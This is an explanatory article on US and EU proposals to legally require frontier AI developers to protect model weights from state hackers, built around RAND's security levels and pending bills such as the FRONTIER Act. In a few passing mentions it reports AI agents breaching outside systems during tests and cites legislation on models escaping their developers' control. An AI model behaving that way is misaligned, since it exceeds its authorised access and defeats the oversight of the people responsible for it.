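# Proposals to legally require frontier AI developers to withstand state attackers

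## Security levels and the attackers they are meant to stop

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Some think tanks, national-security writers and safety researchers want the law to make these companies protect their models against foreign intelligence services, including the best-resourced ones. Supporters mostly worry that a rival state could steal a copy of a model that was very expensive to build and use it however it liked. Critics doubt that a company can reach that level of security at a bearable cost, or object to what a legal requirement would do to competition and the industry's independence from the state. The debate is mainly American, and both sides tend to measure security on a five-level scale that RAND, a nonprofit US research organization, published in 2024.

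### What a thief would take

An AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and they contain everything it has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the files of frontier models in the terabytes. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the file needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

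The file is worth stealing because it is expensive to make but cheap to use. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, and a thousand make about 750 words). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would buy about 16 trillion tokens. The training figures also understate what a thief saves because they leave out talent and infrastructure, as RAND's lead author pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

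A developer also cannot watch for misuse of a stolen copy or cut off whoever is running it, as it can when it sells access to a model. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, added that a thief can strip out the safety training that developers add before release. Thiergart co-leads an industry task force that wants US developers to have the option of RAND's highest level within about three years. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel about protecting research ideas, describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

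Besides weights, attackers can steal other valuable information, such as a model's architecture, and a rival can imitate a model by training on its outputs (distillation). RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not terabytes of numbers, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole weight file.

A theft of model weights might go unnoticed, since copying a file leaves the original in place and working. RAND noted that most intrusions by "advanced persistent threats", the patient and well-funded groups that usually work for states, last years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national-security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a publicly confirmed state theft of frontier weights is therefore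 weak evidence that none has happened, though it isn't evidence that one has. This makes it hard for anyone drafting a law to establish the size of the problem.

A developer cannot cancel stolen model weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card, and the thief can make further copies. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. As far as anyone knows, neither leak involved espionage.

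### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, it listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct techniques that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Some are routine, such as exploiting out-of-date software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others are espionage techniques, such as placing a recruit on the staff, extorting an employee, or reading the faint electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. The most extreme are armed break-in and military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in cases that remain secret.

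The experts then rated, on a scale of one to five, how feasible each technique was for attackers of different strength against an average technology company with ordinary protections. They judged eight of the 38 techniques probably infeasible for criminals and amateurs but feasible for states. Defending against those eight is a good part of the difference between state-level security and good corporate security, and RAND suspected that many companies had not considered them. RAND also stressed that strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another. A company can patch its software perfectly and still have its weights stolen by a bribed engineer or from a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

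RAND sorted attackers into classes by "operational capacity" (OC), which describes the resources behind a single operation, regardless of who is behind it. Each class has a matching security level (SL), at which a system should withstand attackers of that class. The definitions below are from the 2024 report, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Who might mount it | Level meant to stop it |
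|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; hacker groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
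| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | SL5 |

The budgets understate what states can do. RAND pointed out that an intelligence service can reuse secret software flaws it has already paid for, so one more operation costs it far less than the same attack would cost a newcomer.

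### What the upper levels demand

The levels are cumulative: a company at SL4 has also done everything on the lists for SL1 to SL3.

SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. At this level, RAND assumes the attacker already has some unexpected access, so the measures aim to limit what the attacker can do with it. Authorized staff can use the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying them difficult. More than one person must approve sensitive actions, and an elite outside team that knows the system's design tests the defenses by trying to break in.

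SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state agencies. At the most critical points, RAND wants specialized hardware to enforce the rules, because it does not trust software or general-purpose hardware there. One measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. If the file is two terabytes and the outgoing link carries one megabyte a second, copying the whole file would take at least 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. Another measure is confidential computing, in which the chip shields the weights while the model is running. RAND also asks for four independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3, because a state may be able to defeat several at once.

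SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The weights, except for copies that serve customers, are kept on a network with no outside connection, and nobody works near them unsupervised. Hardware and software must come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. The number of independent security layers rises to eight. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", said that companies would probably need help from the national-security community, and called for more research on how to serve customers from such an isolated system. It has since published a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*.

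The lists for the bottom two levels are fairly reliable, since the experts largely agreed on them, but the experts disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some considered limits on outgoing data highly effective and inexpensive in practice, while others considered them useless and harmful to legitimate work. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND wrote the lists to inform security teams' decisions and described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A legislature that copied the SL4 or SL5 list into a statute would give legal force to a rough average of divided expert opinion from 2024.

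### Why "state-level" needs a definition

Security against "nation-states", or "state-level" security, covers both SL4 and SL5 on RAND's scale, though people in this debate often speak of it as one thing. The gap between the two levels is large because an OC5 operation may have ten times the staff and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation, and may go on for years.

The same agency can mount both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The first figure is plausible, since US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cited. Which kind a developer faces depends on how badly a government wants the weights, and the developer has little control over that. Presumably this also changes as models become more useful to governments,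 so a company's security could be sufficient one year and insufficient the next, even if the company has not relaxed it.

If a statute only told developers to "protect model weights against theft by foreign states", a company at SL4 could argue that it had complied because it could probably defeat most of the attacks states normally carry out. A regulator could answer that the most capable state had not yet made a serious attempt. If a theft were then discovered, a court might have to determine how many people and how much money the attacker had committed, which perhaps nobody outside the foreign agency would know.

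RAND's definitions also differ in how reliable the defense must be. An SL4 system can "likely thwart most standard operations" of its attacker class. The claim for SL5 is weaker: one could plausibly say the system would thwart most top-priority operations. Both definitions allow for some successful attacks, so a law that simply forbade the loss of weights to a state would require more than SL5, RAND's highest level. A drafter has to specify both the class of attacker and how reliably the defense must hold, because the phrase "state-level" doesn't specify either.

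RAND's classes are also difficult to write into law because they define attackers by numbers of people and dollars, and AI is changing how much a given number of people can do. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, reported this finding from Anthropic in September 2026. An attacker with an OC2 budget may now have some of the abilities that RAND reserved for OC4. RAND warned that its feasibility scores described the present and might change substantially. A legal definition would probably last longer if it described what the attacker can do, or if an agency had the power to revise it.

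### Where developers stand

No public audit places any frontier developer on the scale. The available estimates are few and come from people with differing degrees of access, but they agree more than one might expect.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, that the most advanced had perhaps begun on parts of SL4, and that some companies were much further behind. Thiergart presented this as a personal assessment, and companies do not disclose which level they have reached. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also places most of them at SL2 or SL3.

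About a year after Thiergart's talk, the situation had changed slightly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, estimates that frontier companies are broadly at SL3 with a few SL4 measures in place. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but it enforces that limit in its network, whereas SL4 calls for hardware. The essay also lists recent lapses at Anthropic. In April 2026, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users. The group used the model, but the essay does not allege that it took the weights. Still, supplier access is one of the attack routes on RAND's list, and the group did not need a state's backing to exploit it.

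The newest assessment comes from security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers, as the Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating. Both articles draw on one newspaper report with unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. It is probably better evidence than the earlier estimates because it rests on actual reviews of the two companies, and its rating is slightly lower than the essay's figure from some months before.

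If the rating is right, OpenAI and Anthropic can keep out most criminals but cannot count on stopping a state agency's routine operations. An SL4 mandate would require them to improve by at least one full level, and an SL5 mandate by at least two.

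## What current laws and pending bills require

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a frontier developer to reach SL4 or SL5, or names any other level on RAND's scale. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks, including how they secure model weights. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" security and lets developers decide much of what that means. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, is voluntary.

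The leading bill among several in Congress is the House's FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the Senate's Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026, and Sen. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act in late 2025. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

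### Three kinds of duty

A legislature can require three things of a developer. It can require the developer to publish how it protects its model weights. It can require reasonable security, meaning the precautions a careful company in the same position would take, and leave a regulator or court to decide afterwards whether the developer took them. Or it can require the developer to meet a standard that the law sets in advance, such as SL4.

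Suppose a company publishes a rule that two people must approve any access to its model weights, and it follows the rule. A foreign intelligence service bribes both people and copies the weights. If the law only requires the company to describe its security practices, the company has complied. If the law requires reasonable security, a regulator could argue that a careful company would also have capped how fast data can leave its network, and the company could answer that few of its competitors had done so. If the law required SL4, an inspector could have failed the company before the theft for lacking that cap, because SL4 includes it regardless of what competitors do.

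Current American laws require a developer to publish its framework and comply with it, so whatever it writes down becomes binding. This gives companies a reason to promise little, since promising more exposes them to more penalties. Customers and journalists can compare frameworks, which gives companies some reason to promise more, but probably not a strong one. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both let a developer redact anything that would endanger its cybersecurity. This is sensible, because a full public account of the defenses would help an attacker, but it makes the public version a poor guide to how well the model weights are protected.

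| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on security | Attacker it names | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework that covers weight security, and follow it | None | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Much the same | None | State authorities |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Much the same | None | Outside auditors and the state |
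| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | "Adequate" security | Non-state attackers and insiders (in the code) | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and follow it | None | Outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Senate bill | Give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model before release | "Foreign entities of concern" | The NSA, which offers advice |
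| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Senate bill | Nothing from developers; the NSA writes guidance | Foreign actors | Nobody |

### How California came to ask for less

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 but which never took effect, is the closest any American legislature has come to requiring security against state attackers. It would have required developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before they began training a covered model. Those protections had to suit the risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with great expertise and significant resources that attacks by several routes, including physical intrusion and deception. The definition did not use the word "state", but it fits an intelligence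 service better than any other attacker. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

SB 1047 still did not specify a required security level. A company at SL3 could have argued that RAND itself considered SL5 impossible in 2024, so failing to reach it was not unreasonable. A court would then have had to choose a point between SL3 and SL5 with little guidance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it picked out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. His veto message did not single out the security clause.

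In December 2024, Sen. Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616, a federal bill that would have created a safety review office in the Commerce Department with authority over the cybersecurity and release of frontier models. An official, rather than the statute, would have set the standard and could have revised it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

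California's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped the general duty of reasonable security. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the law centers on a company-wide plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. Each large developer must publish its plan, including the cybersecurity measures that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". That phrase covers both a teenage hacker and a foreign intelligence service, and the wording does not require the developer to say which of them its defenses would stop.

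The New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written while the Illinois bill awaited the governor's signature, compares all three with an early federal draft and finds much the same duties in each, including publishing a framework that covers the security of model weights. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

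The state laws differ mostly in enforcement. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits, starting in 2027, that compare their conduct with their published frameworks. The auditors don't assess whether a framework is strong enough, so a company that commits only to SL2 measures should pass if it has them all in place.

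The state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that they define such incidents as involving actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A foreign government that secretly copies a model's weights may hurt nobody for years, so under the laws as written, the developer might never have to tell the state government about the theft.

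### The European Union's adequate security

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest security duty now in force. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This amounts to a duty of reasonable security, and it applies to American companies that offer such models in Europe. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

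The main guide to what counts as adequate is a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Providers may sign the code, as OpenAI did, and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* stresses that the code is not binding. Under the code's safety and security chapter, each signatory sets a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its defenses should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and it must take account of the model's current and likely future capabilities.

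The code comes close to addressing state attackers because it requires the company to name its attackers. It lists non-state attackers explicitly but covers states only through a catch-all phrase. A developer of one of the world's best models would struggle to argue that it does not expect foreign intelligence services to take an interest. But the developer writes the security goal, and the Commission would have to argue afterwards that the goal was too low. The third draft, of March 2025, set a definite minimum, RAND's SL3, but the final text left out the RAND scale. Even SL3 would have fallen well short of what supporters of an American mandate want.

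*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs to June 2026, finds an imperfect consensus across these regimes, with disagreement over key definitions and scope. On security, the European rules and the American state laws differ in what an enforcer must show after a theft. The European Commission can judge a developer's protection inadequate even if the developer did everything it had promised, whereas a state attorney general enforcing SB 53 mostly has to show a broken promise or a missing document.

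### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The current federal rule is Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary framework for certain developers to share models with the government before public release, so that agencies can assess them for national-security and cybersecurity risks. It also rules out a licensing requirement. A later president could revoke the order.

The FRONTIER Act would be binding. It would require "large frontier developers", defined by training compute, revenue and spending, to write, publish and comply with a framework much like California's. The framework must include information on how the developer carries out "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Taken alone, this is another requirement only to describe security measures, so a company that relied on passwords and a locked door could satisfy it by saying so.

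The bill differs mainly in its rulemaking. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, which would have to cover every item on the statutory list, including the security of weights. The Under Secretary would review the requirements at least once a year. An Under Secretary who favored security against state attackers could try to require every framework to commit its developer to SL4, and that commitment would be binding because developers must comply with their frameworks. The bill neither directs the Under Secretary to do this nor forbids it.

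If the Under Secretary set a required level of security, a developer would have a fair chance of overturning the rule in court. The FRONTIER Act authorizes minimum requirements for frameworks, which a judge might read as rules about what a framework must discuss rather than how secure the company must be. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and the developer's lawyers would cite that. If Congress wants the Under Secretary to be able to set a level of security, it would be safer to say so in the bill.

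Two kinds of outside reviewer would check compliance. One is an independent auditor, which every large developer would hire once a year to determine whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. The bill requires the auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but not to anyone with experience in counterintelligence or in defending networks against states. Without that experience, the audit may reveal little about protection against theft.

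The very largest developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months. It would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate, which the annual auditor does not have to do. In principle, this could expose a developer whose promises are too weak. However, it would judge adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as mass casualties or more than a billion dollars of damage caused by a model helping with a weapon, doing something like a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

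The bill's definition of a catastrophe leaves out much of what worries supporters of a mandate. A rival government could steal a model and use it to speed up its own research or build better products without any of the listed acts occurring. The verifier could therefore find the company's security adequate even if it left a model worth billions open to such a theft. The bill does treat any theft of weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is harmed, but it only requires the company to report the theft within 72 hours and doesn't set a standard for preventing it.

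One provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could tie the restriction to "specified safeguards or security measures", for example by forbidding a company to run a model until it had moved the weights to an isolated network. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. This emergency power is a poor substitute for a standing requirement because SL4 hardware takes far longer than 45 days to design and install.

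The ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a single violation that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million. That would be noticeable but not ruinous for the largest developers, which the bill defines partly as those spending at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Breaking an emergency order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and someone who does it willfully could go to prison.

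The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing, and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws do, although the word "new" leaves room to argue that existing laws would survive. The list does not include security itself, so on a plain reading a state could still require a developer to protect its weights to a given level, but could not require it to hire an outside auditor to prove that it had. The drafters may not have intended this, and a court might read the clause more broadly.

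The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, an earlier version that Obernolte and Trahan released as a House discussion draft in June, would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, write voluntary security standards. It also called for a report on the security of model weights and data centers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would have audited the measures that protect the weights. That might have produced an official assessment of developers' security, which is still missing. The July bill instead requires the office to report on the market for verification organizations.

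The bill has moved slowly since Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Containment is meant to stop a model from escaping, not to prevent its theft, but some controls, such as limits on outgoing data, serve both purposes.

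Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. The bill also competes with many others for Congress's attention. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers that month, and members added the American AI Security Act in September.

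### The bills that name foreign states

The FRONTIER Act does not specify which attackers a developer must keep out. Warner's and Young's bills mention foreign attackers, but neither would require a developer to stop them.

The Secure A.I. Development Act is the more detailed of the two. It defines a "foreign entity of concern" as a foreign adversary country or anyone under its control or direction, and describes what such an entity might do, including gaining secret access to a developer's systems to transfer technology. It also effectively covers distillation, since it mentions techniques for extracting a model's capabilities to build a foreign one. Drafters of a state-level mandate could borrow much of this language.

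The bill would address this threat through advice and information. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect American networks, would bring companies and others together to develop best practices for supply-chain risks. The NSA would run a pilot program of at least three years to share intelligence with developers that supply the federal government. The bill expressly forbids using the sharing mechanism to set standards or requirements for AI development. A separate board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, would recommend cybersecurity measures and ways to assess the risk from employees, but could not impose them.

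The binding part of Warner's bill would require a developer to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The agency would test the model and share guidance on threats to it and on how foreign actors might use it. A developer that released a model without obtaining this guidance would have seven days to withdraw it and give the NSA access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The bill calls the guidance voluntary, so a developer would have to obtain it but would not have to follow it.

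Even if every company followed the advice, it would come late. Weights are worth stealing as soon as training has produced a capable model, and developers often use their best models internally before selling them. The bill's process starts only when a release is near, so a model that is never sold would never reach the NSA. The arrangement would also give more people access to unreleased models, because the NSA's test-bed would be open to operators of critical infrastructure, other agencies and qualified outside researchers. The bill calls for a secure environment, and the NSA presumably knows how to build one, but RAND's warning about copies outside the main defenses still applies.

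Young's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, as congress.wiki summarizes it, would require the NSA to develop security guidance on threats to AI systems from foreign actors, but would not require developers to act on it. The NSA would identify weak points whose compromise could materially help someone build or take over an advanced system, and recommend ways to protect them and detect attacks. The guidance would include unclassified best practices and possibly a classified annex. The congressional intelligence committees would receive a first report after 180 days and a final one after a year. Young introduced the bill, S. 3202, on November 19, 2025, and it had made no further progress by June 2026.

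A House amendment from June 2026, drafted for Rep. Bob Latta of Ohio, refers more directly to the threat from states. Its list of dangers includes AI that a "covered nation" might steal or weaponize (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In defense procurement law, the source of the term, it means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The next item on the list is the unauthorized copying of model weights. The passage does not set a level of protection.

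Congress could combine these approaches by having the NSA describe the attackers and the measures most likely to stop them, and having the Under Secretary turn those measures into minimum requirements under the FRONTIER Act. Nothing in the current bills connects these two steps. Warner's and Young's bills leave the NSA's guidance optional, and the FRONTIER Act does not require the Under Secretary to consult the agency.

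## The case for a legal duty

Supporters of a mandate doubt that companies will reach state-level security on their own, however good the advice they get. Their reasons have more to do with economics than with espionage. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. If a rival state stole the weights of a frontier model, the public would suffer grave harm.
2. The developer would bear only part of that harm, so it will spend less on prevention than the public interest requires.
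3. A developer that spends heavily on security while its competitors do not will fall behind them.
4. A developer can withdraw a voluntary promise once keeping it becomes expensive.
5. The state must therefore set a minimum level of security that binds every developer at once.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out much of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Later advocates rely on different steps, some much stronger than others.

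### The harm and who bears it

National-security writers mostly fear that the United States will lose its lead. *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that stealing a model becomes more attractive as training costs rise, especially for China, because US export controls limit its access to the best chips. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) was less optimistic than before that ideology would restrain Chinese hacking, and thought the ruling party now treats cyber operations as one tool among many for acquiring American technology.

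Safety researchers who favor a legal duty tend to worry more about what a model could do than about which country is ahead. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others wrote that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and plausibly existential risks (ARI, 2026). The letter is about safety rules in general, but the worry also applies to theft, since a thief would run the copy without the developer's safeguards. On this view, a theft would be dangerous even if the United States had no lead to lose or the thief were a criminal gang.

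Both versions are weakest on how long the harm would last. OpenAI predicted in its April 2026 cybersecurity action plan that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written after the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek, cites expert estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind. If a rival would have built a comparable model in eight months anyway, the theft gains it about eight months. That could be decisive in a crisis, but it is a smaller harm than permanently losing a lead.

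The claim that the developer bears only part of the harm is easier to defend. The developer can keep selling its model after a theft. It loses any customers who switch to the copy, and some of its reputation if the theft becomes public. If the thief keeps the copy inside a military laboratory and nobody finds out, the developer may lose almost nothing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a security program costs $400 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a theft from 20 percent to 10 percent. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The program then saves the company an average of $200 million a year, half of what it costs, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will turn it down. If the manager also counted everyone else's losses, the average saving would be $2.2 billion a year, more than five times the program's cost. Economists call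 the $20 billion an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision.

The example depends heavily on the company's own loss. If a theft cost the company $5 billion, the program would save it $500 million a year, and the company would buy it without any law. Frontier developers have a lot to lose, since much of their value comes from having something competitors lack. So the argument gives good reason to think that companies spend too little on security, but it doesn't show by how much, and nobody has a reliable figure for either loss.

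### Competition and the weakest developer

Security costs money and slows research. Researchers get less done when they need a colleague's approval to access the model weights or must work on an isolated network. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons, because a lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown falls behind other labs, although the country would be better off if every lab accepted the same slowdown. Buyers do little to correct this because they can't judge a lab's security without public audits, so a company with excellent security has trouble charging more for it.

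OpenAI has made a similar point about safety, arguing that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org. The summary also reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

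That pause is some evidence against the premise, since OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage that no law required. The circumstances were unusual, though. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI as joining Anthropic in a pledge to slow down, in a month when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic went viral and companies disclosed that AI agents had breached outside systems during tests. A company may find it easier to hold back when a close competitor has promised to do the same and the public is watching. Either condition seems less likely to last through years of expensive and mostly invisible security work. The premise is probably right that companies face steady pressure, but they can sometimes resist it.

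Competition matters more because the public's protection depends on every company's security. A rival state that wants a frontier model needs only one, and it can take it from whichever developer guards its weights worst. Suppose five developers have comparable models, a foreign service mounts a campaign against each, and each developer has an 85 percent chance of withstanding it. If success or failure at one company doesn't change the odds at another, the chance that all five withstand the attacks is 0.85 to the fifth power, or about 44 percent. If one of the five has only a 20 percent chance, the figure falls to about 10 percent.

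| Each developer's chance of withstanding its campaign | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| All five at 85 percent | 44 percent |
| Four at 85 percent, one at 20 percent | 10 percent |
| Four at 95 percent, one at 20 percent | 16 percent |
| Four certain to hold, one at 20 percent | 20 percent |
| All five at 98 percent | 90 percent |

If one of five companies has only a one-in-five chance of withstanding a state attacker, the chance that all five hold cannot exceed one in five, however much the four careful companies spend. The weak company also reduces each careful company's incentive to improve. A careful company that raises its own chance of holding from 85 to 95 percent raises the chance that all five hold by about one percentage point, compared with about five points if there were no weak company in the group.

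The table's assumption that thefts are independent is probably false. Developers buy chips, software and cloud services from many of the same suppliers, so one flaw could expose several companies at once. Thefts would then come in clusters, and the chance that all five companies hold would be higher than in the table. If five equally secure companies were always either all breached or all safe, that chance would be 85 percent. An attacker that fails at one company and puts the leftover effort into the next would lower the chance. In either case, the chance that all five hold cannot exceed the chance that the weakest one does.

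The example also assumes that the state attacks every developer. That is plausible for routine OC4 operations, but OC5 operations are scarce enough that the state might attack only one. If it chose the weakest developer, the chance of keeping the model safe would be 20 percent, however well the other four had protected themselves.

The assumption that the models are comparable matters more. If the lagging developer's best model is a year behind, its theft gives the attacker much less, and the public has less reason to make that developer meet the leaders' security standard.

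### Promises that companies can withdraw

The federal government responded to the alarm of September 2026 mainly with another set of promises. Lau and colleagues report that on September 29 top AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. Meanwhile, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The signers of the letter to the Senate had already complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

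A developer can weaken a voluntary security commitment without anyone's permission. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first put its stricter ASL-3 security standard into effect, it revised its voluntary safety policy so that the standard no longer had to hold against insiders with access to the systems that process its models' weights. The company may have had sensible reasons, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but outsiders could do little except object.

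State laws have since made published frameworks binding, but a developer can still replace its framework with a weaker one. The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) proposed to governments in June would have developers describe how they modify their frameworks, which implies that the frameworks will change.

The premise shows only that companies can retreat from a promise. Whether they will depends on how hard the promise is to keep, and one revision by one company is weak evidence of a pattern. A company should also be able to drop a measure that turns out to be useless. Congress can also repeal a law, but it would have to do so in public, and usually slowly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, concedes the main point by calling for more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies.

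### From too little security to a legal minimum

The weakest step in the argument is its conclusion that the law should set a minimum level of security. Even if the earlier steps are true, and developers underspend on security because others bear the loss and competitors would gain, a legal minimum is only one remedy. The government could also pay for some of the security, require it of companies that want federal contracts, or make developers liable for the damage a stolen model does. Each would change developers' incentives without requiring a regulator to choose a level of security for the whole industry.

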